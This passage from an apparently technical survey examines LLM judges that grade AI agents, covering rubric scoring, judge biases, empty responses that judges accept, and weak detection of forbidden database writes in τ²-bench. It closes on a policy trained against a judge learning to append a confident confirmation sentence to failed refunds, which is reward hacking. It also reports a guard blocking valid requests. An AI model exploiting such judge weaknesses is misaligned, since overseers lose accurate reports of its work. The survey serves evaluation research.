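A rubric can contain desired criteria with positive weights and faults with negative weights. One common way to turn the judge's answers into a score between 0 and 1 is

score = [Σ w · c + Σ |v| · (1 − d)] / [Σ w + Σ |v|],

where w is the weight of a desired criterion and c is 1 if the attempt meets it. For a fault, v is the negative weight and d is 1 if the attempt contains the fault. Avoiding a fault therefore earns as much as meeting a criterion of the same size.

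Suppose the rubric for the kettle refund gives 5 for following rules that the agent looked up, 3 for telling the customer the right amount and destination, 2 for a clear and courteous message, and −4 for confirming something that did not happen. An agent that meets the first two criteria, writes a confusing message and avoids the fault scores

(5 + 3 + 0 + 4) / (5 + 3 + 2 + 4) = 12/14, or 0.86.

Another convention sums the signed weights and divides by the positive total, which gives 8/10 = 0.80. An agent that does nothing would earn 4/14 = 0.29 under the first formula, for avoiding the fault, and 0 under the second. The choice doesn't affect GRPO, though, because if X is the signed sum, the scores are (X + 4)/14 and X/10, which give the same advantages after GRPO standardizes them within the group. The choice would matter if the designer raised negative scores to 0, because attempts with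 different faults would then earn the same reward.

Even when a judge scores each item separately, one mistake can affect several items. In the gift-card run, a judge that checks the refund call gives credit only for the courteous message and scores the run 2/14, or 0.14. A judge that relies on the closing message gets the two largest criteria and the fault wrong, and scores it 14/14. Gupta and Joshi also distinguish wrong verdicts from wrong criteria, because a better judge fixes only the verdicts. If the rubric omits the requirement that the customer confirm the refund, even a perfect judge will reward an agent that skips this step.

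### Trained judges and judges that reason

Among models trained to grade, a discriminative reward model outputs a number directly. A generative one writes text, often its reasoning, before the verdict.

A generative judge can be trained on questions, reference answers, responses and verdicts. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on 160,000 such examples, with verdicts from the larger model Qwen2.5-72B. A judge trained this way can learn to repeat the larger model's mistakes, but the training still improved its accuracy. On 500 answers that people had also graded, its agreement with the human grades rose from a kappa of 0.80 to 0.91, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4o.

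Prompted judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that an LLM judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Its Youden's J (1 minus the sum of the two error rates) is therefore about 0.50, compared with 0.90 for a rule-based matcher on the same test. Trained reward models can instead reject too many right answers. On another set, AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2% of right answers but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

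As with answer matchers, these rates depend on which model wrote the answers. In another study in the survey, a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

More reasoning does not always improve a judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten recent reasoning models as judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium changed neither their accuracy nor the direction of their errors. But the judges were given the correct answer, so the task needed little reasoning, and the result may not hold for long trajectories or for tasks without a reference answer.

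### Position

A judge that compares two answers may favor the first or the second because of its position, which is called position bias. To test for this, an evaluator shows the judge each pair twice, with the order swapped. A judge without position bias should usually pick the same answer both times.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran this test on 21 judges and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The bias was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. If there are no ties, 0.192 means one position wins about 69% of the time. Newer models were not always less biased, since GPT-4o had a lower bias (0.045) than GPT-5.4. However, Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of GPT-5.4 and several other models, so these models' bias may differ in normal use.

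This measure shows only the net preference, so a judge that favors whichever answer comes first in some pairs and whichever comes second in equally many has a bias of 0, even though its verdicts depend on the order. The flip rate, which is the share of pairs where the verdict changes after the swap, also counts the order effects that cancel out. Across 16 judges, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers.

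The usual remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare each pair in both orders and count a preference only if the two verdicts agree. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which this correction raised consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. Running both orders doubles the number of calls, and pairs with conflicting verdicts have to count as ties or go to another grader.

### Length

Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in answer length and the judge's choice was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Studies from 2023, by contrast, had attributed 20% to 40% of the variation in verdicts to length.

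This is encouraging, but a correlation so close to zero is somewhat surprising. Good answers are often longer, so even an unbiased judge might choose longer answers slightly more often. The correlation doesn't control for answer quality. A stricter test is to write a longer and a shorter version of the same answer, with the same content, and check whether the score changes. Norman and colleagues used one set of instructions and warn against assuming that length bias has disappeared elsewhere.

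A developer who finds a length bias can adjust the scores for length or balance the lengths in the judge's training data. Plan-RewardBench controls for length and formatting in its hard pairs, so a judge can't succeed on them by choosing the longer trajectory. Neither study measured how much these corrections reduce the bias.

### Preference for a model's own answers

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models recognize their own text and favor it. This bias is difficult to measure because a strong model's answers may be better than those it is compared with. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of its own answers and 60% of another model's, while human graders accept 75% and 65%. The gap is 20 points under the judge and 10 under the human graders, so the judge's excess preference for its own answers is 10 points. If a program can check the answers, the evaluator can instead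 compare only answers that are equally correct.

There are few recent figures on whether LLM judges favor answers from their own model family. *OSWorld-Pro* raised this question about GPT-5.6 Sol, which graded models from its own family, but could not settle it without more human labels. *MedRedFlag* (2026), a study of health questions that contain false assumptions, had Claude Opus 4.5 regrade answers that GPT-5 had graded, including GPT-5's own. With Claude as the judge, the share of GPT-5's answers that addressed the false assumption rose from 88% to 92%, and the share that went along with it rose from 73% to 74%. This gives no sign that GPT-5 had favored itself, but it is one narrow check, and two language models may share preferences that people do not have.

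The simplest remedy for self-preference is to use a judge from a different family than the models it grades. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a 2024 study in which a panel of varied smaller judges reduced this bias. For Plan-RewardBench, Wang and colleagues used one set of models to write the trajectories and a separate set to label them.

### Prompt wording

An evaluator can measure a judge's sensitivity to its prompt by changing the instructions and keeping the graded work the same. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared a minimal prompt with two more detailed ones that included examples. Each judge decided whether 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to difficult questions matched the correct answers. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and changed little between prompts, but with the detailed prompts, the share of a judge's errors that came from accepting wrong answers fell by 28.9 percentage points. Changing the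 judge model moved this share by up to 56.1 points.

The change is small in absolute terms. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes 21 errors in 600 verdicts, and 28.9% of those is about six. They could still matter in training if the wrong acceptances share a cause that a policy can learn to trigger.

The 96.5% is probably somewhat too high, because the correct labels came partly from the judges themselves. When at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort agreed on a case, their majority verdict became the label. People resolved only the other 47 cases. An error that nearly all the judges shared would count as correct.

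The numerical scale can matter more than the wording. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the judges rate the toxicity of sentences and compared the ratings with human ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, the judges' ratings were on average 0.31 points too high after conversion to a 1-to-7 scale, probably because the judges treated 0 as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. Detailed prompts reduced the average error across all scales from 0.21 to 0.12 points. Avoiding scales where zero has a special meaning and describing what each level means should therefore reduce the error.

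### Confidence and authority

A judge may also rate a claim as true because of who makes it or how confidently they write. An evaluator can test for the effect of the source by attributing the same claim to different people. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) gave models 800 claims to fact-check and varied the stated job of the person who posted each one. It also varied the person's star sign, which has no bearing on the truth, to measure how much an irrelevant detail changes the answers. The job counts as having an effect only if it changes the answers more than the star sign does.

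The study also included the person's record of false posts, which should matter. All seven models responded to this record on the study's main measure, but the true-or-false verdicts of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed. A test that relies on one-word verdicts could therefore also miss an effect of job titles on these three models.

Judges can also reject too many true claims. On redacted versions of the claims, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled 68% to 70% of the true ones as false. Their balanced accuracy was 0.62 and 0.63, which implies that they also labeled more than 90% of the false claims as false.

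The same design would work for testing bias toward a confident tone. An evaluator could write each wrong answer once hesitantly and once confidently, and use two neutral rewordings to measure how much scores vary from rewording alone. Removing job titles before grading is easy, but removing the tone requires rewriting the answer. It is unclear how large this bias is in current judges or how much either remedy helps.

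### Approval of answers with no content

Judges can approve responses that contain no answer. Zhao and colleagues discovered this when a policy in training began to produce almost nothing but short opening phrases. They then tested a range of judges on questions from five datasets, giving them the correct answer each time along with one of ten responses without content, such as a single punctuation mark.

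| Judge | Empty answers accepted | Kappa with human graders on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to grade | 1.1% | 0.91 |
| The same, with empty answers added to the training data | 0.1% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agrees with people almost as well as GPT-4o does on ordinary answers, yet it accepts two thirds of the empty ones. A validation set of ordinary answers would not reveal this failure. The acceptance rate for empty answers also varies by subject. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of them on a general set but 28.2% on competition mathematics.

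For the last row, Zhao and colleagues took the first sentences of 20,000 generated solutions, which contain little of substance, and labeled them wrong. The trained judge rejected nearly all the test responses, although none were in its training data. But most of the improvement over the original 7B model came from the ordinary grading data, which had already reduced the rate from 12.6% to 1.1%.

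Removing the question from the prompt also helped in mathematics, where the judge needs only the response and the correct answer. Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. Asking for written reasoning and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72B model but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7B model.

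None of these judges is current, and it is unclear whether newer ones make the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi's survey, which covers work up to September 2026, still uses GPT-4o and o1 as its examples of proprietary judges and gives the same figures for them. It also describes a later attack that used automatically chosen additions to a response to fool open judges. At worst, the judges accepted between 23% and 58% of wrong answers, depending on the model family. A developer can test for the simplest version of the problem by including empty answers in every validation set.

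### Why nine judges are worth about two

A majority vote would remove most mistakes if judges made them independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine judges from seven model families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority choice of 100 people counted as the correct label.

The number of effective votes depends on the average correlation φ between two judges' errors:

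effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ),

where k is the number of judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The first five already provide 1.96. However many similar judges a developer adds, the number cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges reached 72.0% accuracy by majority vote, and the best single judge reached 71.8%. With the same individual error rates but independent errors, the panel would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy or using more advanced statistical methods recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

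A panel can still be worthwhile if nobody knows which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% individually, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge chosen at random. Finding the best judge requires labeled examples, and a developer who has enough of them may not need the panel.

The exact number may not carry over to agent tasks. Kohli tested judges such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the judges' shared "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But the result was similar (2.0 effective votes) on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

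### A repeatable judge can still be wrong

A judge is repeatable if it gives the same verdict each time it sees the same material, and valid if the verdict reflects what the developer wants to measure. A judge that always chooses the first answer, for example, is perfectly repeatable but not valid.

Norman and colleagues found milder versions of this in two of 16 judges. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest agreement of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988 and 0.125. The high agreement is not very informative, because Norman and colleagues ran the judges at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. In earlier work they cite, judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

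The gap can be larger for agents. On τ²-bench, Im had a judge grade 2,160 customer-service episodes. It repeated its verdict in 98.2% of them but agreed with the final-state comparison in only 56.2%. The comparison agreed with human labels on task correctness in about 82% of a smaller sample. If that rate held for all the episodes, the judge would have been right in at most about 74% of them (56.2% + 18%).

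Agreement with human labels is a better test of a judge than repetition, but the result depends on how evaluators calculate it. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of human verdicts on MT-Bench but had a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it, because an 84.9% match on three equally common labels (first, second or tie) would give a kappa of 0.77. The likely reason for the rest is that the 84.9% leaves out pairs that people considered ties, while kappa includes them. A single benchmark can also be misleading, since Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

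Agreement with labels can also overstate how well a judge works. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that graders that ignore the quality being judged still reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. It recommends testing whether the verdict changes when an edit changes the answer's quality, as well as whether it stays the same after irrelevant edits.

### Testing a judge before use

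Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a review of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge checked it against human judgment. The Judge Reliability Harness, a free program from the research institute RAND, makes judges easier to check. It takes a benchmark and a judge with its instructions, creates altered versions of the benchmark's responses, and counts how often the judge gives the expected score (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, *Judge Reliability Harness*, 2026).

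| Test | Change to the response | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Label flip | Rewritten so that it breaks the rubric | The verdict changes |
| Format | Different spacing, blank lines or indentation | The score stays the same |
| Paraphrase | Different words, same meaning | The score stays the same |
| Length | Longer or shorter, same content | The score stays the same |
| Repetition | None | The score stays the same |
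| Graded examples | New responses written for each score level | The judge gives the intended score |
| Edited agent transcript | Steps changed to break or satisfy the rubric | The verdict matches the edited version |

A language model writes the altered responses, another can check them, and a person can accept, edit or reject each one. Human review is important for agents because people had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts that the program had edited to break the rubric, mainly because the safety guardrails of GPT-4o, the editing model, interfered. If an uncorrected transcript still satisfied the rubric, a judge that graded it correctly would have been marked wrong.

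Dev and colleagues used the harness to test four judges on each of four benchmarks, and no judge was reliable on all of them. Three of the benchmarks included formatting tests, and on two of those, changes in formatting reduced reliability more than changes in wording or meaning did. The judges were least stable on student essays, which they scored from 1 to 6, while the other benchmarks required a yes or no.

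The agent test shows why an evaluator should check both whether a judge misses violations and whether it reports violations that are not there. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly judged 15 of 16 transcripts edited to satisfy the rubric but only 11 of 16 edited to break it. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 12 and 14 right, respectively, so it missed fewer violations but reported more false ones. These differences amount to only a few transcripts and could be chance. The other benchmarks had only ten source responses each, and a judge that passes nine of ten tests could have a true pass rate from about 60% to 98%. The results are therefore more useful as a demonstration of the harness than as a ranking of the four judges.

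## How accurate are LLM judges on long agent trajectories?

The record of a support conversation or a software repair is much longer than a single answer, and the evidence for a verdict may be one line in the middle of a tool's output. In published results, LLM judges on these long records range from barely better than guessing to about as good as people. Much of this variation comes from what the judge has to decide. Deciding whether a report cites a particular source is easier than deciding whether a whole conversation went as it should.

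### Whole attempts

AgentRewardBench (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), an early large test of LLM judges, contains 1,302 trajectories of agents operating websites. Experts recorded whether each agent succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself, and the researchers compared 12 LLM judges and the websites' rule-based checks with these labels. According to Im, the rule-based checks reported fewer successes than the experts did, so a judge that passes more attempts than such a check is not necessarily too lenient.

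Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, tests whether a judge can pick the better of two trajectories for the same task. It has 1,171 pairs. Three language models scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and a pair stayed in the set only if a further comparison confirmed the order. Two people also chose the better trajectory in 291 pairs, and their agreement with each other (kappa) ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 depending on the kind of task. This agreement suggests that the choices are fairly clear, but it doesn't measure how often the models' labels are right.

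The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 69.96% accuracy over seven groups of tasks, where guessing would score 50%. A trained reward model with 70 billion parameters averaged 69.21%. No judge was best in every group. GPT-5 led on refusals of unsafe requests with 84.8%, but scored 45.8% on the hard multi-turn planning tasks. The planning group has only 73 pairs, so GPT-5's score there is consistent with guessing.

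Wang and colleagues deliberately made many of the worse trajectories hard to recognize, for example by slightly editing a good one. The 70% figure therefore doesn't estimate accuracy on ordinary pairs, where one attempt may be obviously broken. It may be more relevant to GRPO training, where the attempts in a group often differ only slightly.

Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing. It fell most steeply for judges that read both trajectories in one prompt, and more gradually for reward models that score each trajectory separately. The evidence for the longest inputs is thin because few pairs can exceed 32,000 tokens. The longest single trajectory has about 29,600 tokens, and the group averages lie between 1,200 and 6,600.

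### One requirement at a time

Judges do much better when the question is narrow. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 cases. In each case, the judge receives one requirement and an agent's research report or coding trajectory, and decides whether the work meets the requirement. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, averaged over four categories of requirement.

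| | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,615 | 843 |
| Average length | 7,100 tokens | 49,400 tokens |
| Human graders | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |

The best judge is as accurate as people on reports and about one point behind them on coding trajectories. The human figures need some care because they are measured against labels that came from the same annotators. Two groups labeled every case independently and agreed on 90.4% of them, and the researchers then settled the disagreements. In each disagreement one group was right and the other wrong, so the two groups average 95.2% raw accuracy against the final labels. When both groups made the same error, it became the final label, so they were scored as correct and a judge that gave the right answer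 was scored as wrong.

Even with an error rate of around 10% per requirement, a judge using a 20-item rubric would get about two items wrong on each coding trajectory.

Peng and colleagues examined the strongest models' errors and found two main kinds. Some judges accept partial evidence as meeting the whole requirement, and others add conditions that the requirement doesn't contain, such as a particular wording. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding trajectories and too permissive on reports, so a judge that is strict in one setting may not be strict in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made largely different mistakes, with an average overlap of 16% on reports and 21% on coding. A panel of these three might therefore gain more from voting than the nine judges in Kohli's test did, although Peng and colleagues tested only repeated votes by the same judge. Most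 of the improvement came within the first three or five votes, because more votes can't remove an error that the judge makes every time.

Checking each requirement in a separate call requires a lot of repeated reading when the trajectory is long. With a ten-item rubric, the judge reads an average coding trajectory of 49,400 tokens ten times, for a total of 494,000 tokens. Putting several items into one call avoids most of this repetition, and it had little effect on accuracy for research reports. On coding trajectories, however, all six models that Peng and colleagues tested this way lost accuracy once a call contained four or five items, often by more than ten points.

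A stricter prompt had no consistent effect either. On coding trajectories, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, a stronger judge, by 9.2 points.

### Single steps

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which steps of an attempt were good. People labeled 8,509 steps from 1,000 trajectories of web research, tool use and customer service. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but changes little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Steps that depend on an earlier mistake also get −1 until the agent corrects it. If the kettle agent sends the refund to a gift card and then writes a closing message about the refund, both steps get −1.

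The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning on, labeled 81.6% of the steps correctly. In 65.8% of the trajectories, it found the position of the first mistake or correctly reported that there was none. The two annotators agreed on 89.1% of the step labels, but they had seen suggested labels from three models, which could have influenced them. When other people labeled 100 trajectories without suggestions, they matched the original labels on 84.1% of the steps, so the gap between the best judge and people is smaller than the 89.1% agreement suggests.

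The strongest proprietary and open models both gave +1 too often. They had the most trouble recognizing steps that deserved a 0, which they usually mistook for useful ones. Such steps are hard to judge because a search that finds nothing may look pointless or sensible depending on what the agent does with the result ten turns later.

Step labels of this quality can still help choose among finished attempts. Fan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning choose one of eight attempts at each GAIA question. When it used only its verdicts on the final results, 56.6% of the chosen answers were correct. Adding its step labels raised this to 64.2%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 53 questions, in which case the gain would be four questions.

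### A judge that passed almost everything

The τ²-bench study by Im shows that a judge can look dependable and still be nearly useless for finding failures. Two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, each attempted 50 airline and 40 retail tasks three times in each of four setups, for a total of 2,160 episodes. The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read each transcript twice, including the tool calls, and returned pass or fail. It did not see the correct final database or the company's rules.

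This judge repeated its verdict in 98.2% of the episodes but agreed with the benchmark's check of the final state in 56.2%. The counts behind the second figure can be calculated from the numbers Im reports.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state check passes | 1,136 | 17 | 1,153 |
| Final-state check fails | 929 | 78 | 1,007 |
| Total | 2,065 | 95 | 2,160 |

The judge passed 95.6% of all episodes, including 92.3% of those that failed the check. A judge that passed every episode would have agreed with the check in 53.4% of them, 2.8 points less than the actual judge did. The actual judge's kappa with the check, which corrects agreement for chance, is about 0.07. Its consistency is also less impressive because two graders that each passed a random 95.6% of episodes would match on about 92% of them.

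The final-state check can be wrong too, so two people labeled 120 of the episodes without seeing any automatic verdict. They assessed whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. Im weighted the sample to represent all 2,160 episodes. The judge matched the human labels on task correctness in 58.4% of episodes. It wrongly passed 39.9% of all episodes and wrongly failed 1.8%.

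Eleven of the labeled episodes contained a forbidden write, where the agent changed the database when the rules required it to refuse. In one episode, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the airline's rules don't allow her to cancel. The agent cancels it, and the conversation ends politely. The judge passed all 11 episodes, both without the policy document and with all of it. In those transcripts, each tool reply was cut to 600 characters. With complete transcripts, the judge passed 10 of the 11 without the policy and all 11 with it.

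A simple rule that uses no language model caught all 11 forbidden writes. It compares whether the task calls for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. The rule catches these cases by definition, because Im counted an episode as a forbidden write only if the agent had made an unexpected change. It doesn't check what the change was, so a kettle refund sent to a gift card would pass because the task calls for a refund. The rule missed 29 of the 53 episodes in which people disagreed with the agent's decision about a change. In 25 of those 29, the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

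### Stronger judges, with and without the policy

Im then gave stronger judges the complete transcripts of the 120 labeled episodes. The last column averages the share of fully correct episodes that a grader passed and the share of wrong decisions about database changes that it caught. These averages describe the labeled sample and aren't weighted to represent all episodes.

| Grader | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) | Average of the two rates |
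|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 | 0.62 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 24 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Final-state check | 0 | 40 | 9 | 0.80 |

Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better than the older models and agreed with people on task correctness in 73.7% of cases after weighting. With the policy, it caught every forbidden write, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 episodes that people judged fully correct, and its agreement on task correctness fell to 58.0%.

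Im concludes that the policy made this judge stricter without making it better at telling good episodes from bad ones. The labels support that conclusion, but they may also explain part of the result. The annotators had trouble agreeing on policy compliance, so they counted an episode as compliant if its final state followed the policy, regardless of missteps the agent corrected along the way. A judge given the policy may have failed episodes for skipped lookups or missing confirmations, which the annotators had agreed to overlook. Even under the simpler definition, the annotators' kappa on compliance was only 0.31. Answering "compliant" every time would match the labels in 68.8% of cases, and no automatic grader did better than that on this question.

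The counts are so small that passing 6 of 11 forbidden writes is consistent with a true pass rate from about 23% to 83%, and the uncertainty is larger if several of the 11 come from the same task. All the judges came from OpenAI, the tasks covered two kinds of customer service, and the agents were models from April 2025. The two annotators were Im, the study's only author, and a colleague. The finding that weak judges miss most forbidden writes is fairly secure within this setting, but the exact rates may not apply to other judges or tasks.

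Other work on τ²-bench found similar results. Im cites a study by Advani (2026) of 9,876 trajectories, in which judges identified failed episodes with an AUROC of at most 0.65. AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a random failed episode worse than a random successful one, so guessing would give 0.5.

The study also tested a language model as a guard that checks each change before the agent makes it. Without a guard, 11.1% of episodes contained a forbidden write, nearly all of them in the airline tasks. The guards did not significantly reduce this rate, and in the retail tasks they sometimes blocked valid requests. In one case, the guard rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The status appeared at character 950 of a tool reply, but the program had given the guard only the first 800 characters. Shortening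 trajectories to save money can cause the same error in a judge.

### Mistakes that come with agents

Some of a judge's errors have no counterpart in single answers. Wang and colleagues describe several that recurred in Plan-RewardBench, without giving their frequency.

Judges often preferred an agent that made needless tool calls to one that answered directly. If a customer asks for information the agent has just given her, checking the database again adds nothing, but it can make the agent seem thorough. Some judges also counted it as error recovery when an agent repeated a failed call with exactly the same arguments, even though the agent had not tried to fix anything.

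Weak judges also missed changes of instruction. Suppose the kettle customer asks for a refund and then decides she wants a replacement. A judge may reward an agent that completes the refund because it carried out the original plan correctly. Similarly, judges often failed to penalize an unsafe action at the end of a trajectory when it followed many harmless and helpful turns.

Judges can also miss a specific violation when a response seems right overall. In an example based on a case from RuVerBench, a user asks a coding agent to paste a secret key, and the agent refuses but quotes a confidential instruction from its developer as the reason. This breaks the requirement not to reveal those instructions, but the judge accepts the response because the agent protected the key. A correct final answer may hide defects in the same way. Im cites work by Mohammadi (2026) in which judges found only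 45% of the defects in trajectories that ended with the right answer.

A judge may also prefer the longer of two trajectories. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, proposes testing for this directly by adding redundant repeated steps to a correct trajectory and counting how often the judge prefers the padded version. KC gives no results for agents, so the size of this bias is still unknown. The test needs few resources, so a developer can run it on any judge. The same method works for futile retries and needless calls, because whoever edits the trajectory knows which version is worse.

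### Why some tests show near-human accuracy

In the results above, GPT-5.4 was close to people on coding trajectories, but GPT-5.6 Sol rejected most correct conversations when it had the rules. Several differences between the tests account for much of this gap. The first is how specific the criteria are. A judge asked "Did this episode succeed?" has to work out what success means and then check all of it. For *SkillForgeBench*, a benchmark of 842 office and technical tasks, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had two experts split complex rules into single requirements and give each one explicit conditions for pass and fail. In OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly as good as people at recognizing a completed subgoal but much worse at judging whether a subgoal was feasible, which is a vaguer question.

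The judge may also have information that the agent lacked. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents on incomplete requests, such as booking the user's usual restaurant. The agent has to infer the restaurant from past activity and ask for the time and the number of guests. The judge receives the user's profile, the hidden details of the request, the rubric and the full trajectory with screenshots, so it can compare the booking with the intended values. This is close to checking against a reference answer. Im's judges had to work out the right result from the conversation and, at best, a long policy document.

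Test designers also remove or alter ambiguous cases. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original requirements because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify, and Ning and colleagues changed the user's recorded history wherever it didn't support a clear preference. Both choices are sensible, since a label that people can't agree on is a poor standard, but a deployed judge still has to grade ambiguous cases and will probably be less accurate on them. Plan-RewardBench also discards ambiguous pairs, but then favors pairs that are hard to tell apart, which lowers accuracy.

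A judge's accuracy also depends on what share of the cases are good. In iPrefBench, Claude Opus 5 met 91.6% of the criteria about carrying out the requested action but 51.3% of those that depended on asking the user. If these rates are right, a judge that passed everything would be correct about 92% of the time on the first kind and 51% on the second. People can also agree often because most of their ratings are high. Two experts rated the quality of SkillForgeBench's tasks and rubrics from 1 to 5, and 95.9% of their ratings differed by at most one point. But the average rating was about 4.5, and two people who picked 4 or 5 at random would never differ by more than one point. The 95.9% figure is about the quality of Li and colleagues' benchmark, so it shouldn't be read as the accuracy of its judge.

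A judge that is accurate on single criteria can still be inaccurate on whole tasks. SkillForgeBench grades the finished work on about eight criteria per task, and its strict score requires the agent to meet all of them. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that an agent has met, and these errors are independent, it will fail 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%, of the tasks in which the agent met all eight.

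### What a pass rate says about true success

Suppose that 95% of an agent's episodes are good and a judge passes all of them, good and bad. It agrees with a perfect grader in 95% of cases. The agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so

κ = (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0.

If 95% of episodes are good, a judge that accepts every episode agrees with the correct labels 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and bad episodes) is only 0.5. A report of 95% agreement therefore means little without the share of good episodes or, better, the judge's accuracy on good and bad episodes separately.

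With those two rates, an evaluator can correct a measured pass rate. Suppose a judge passes 70% of an agent's episodes. On a labeled sample, it judged 95% of the good episodes and 60% of the bad ones correctly, so it passes 40% of the bad ones. If s is the true success rate, then

0.70 = 0.95 · s + 0.40 · (1 − s),

which gives s = 0.30/0.55, or about 55%. The judge has overstated the agent's success by 15 points. This is the same correction as the one for random errors in a reward, applied to an average.

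The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the two rates. If the 60% comes from 50 bad episodes, its standard error is about 7 points. That error alone means the true success rate could be between roughly 43% and 66%. The labeled sample should also come from the agent under test, because a judge's error rates can change with the model it grades.

The correction is unreliable when the judge hardly distinguishes good episodes from bad ones. Im's main judge passed 98.5% of the episodes that satisfied the final-state check and 92.3% of those that didn't. With these exact rates, the correction converts the judge's overall pass rate of 95.6% into the true success rate of 53%. If the evaluator had estimated the 92.3% rate one point too low, the corrected result would be 60%, and one point too high would give 45%. Labeling enough episodes to measure the judge's rates that precisely would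 take more work than labeling a sample of the agent's episodes and estimating its success rate directly.

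## What happens when a model is trained against an LLM judge?

Like an automatic check, a judge that is accurate on a fixed test set can become unreliable in training, because the policy produces more of whatever the judge rewards. Suppose 30% of a support agent's refunds are right, 69% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong but end with a confident confirmation that always leads the judge to accept them. If the judge also accepts every right refund and 5% of the ordinary wrong ones, it is correct in about 96% of cases, but it rewards the wrong refunds that end with a confident confirmation as much as the right ones.

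The result of further training depends on which behavior is easier to learn. A correct refund needs different lookups for each customer, but the confirming sentence can be the same every time. If the policy learns to add that sentence to every failed attempt, the judge accepts every attempt and its accuracy falls to 30%.

### A weak judge and a strong one

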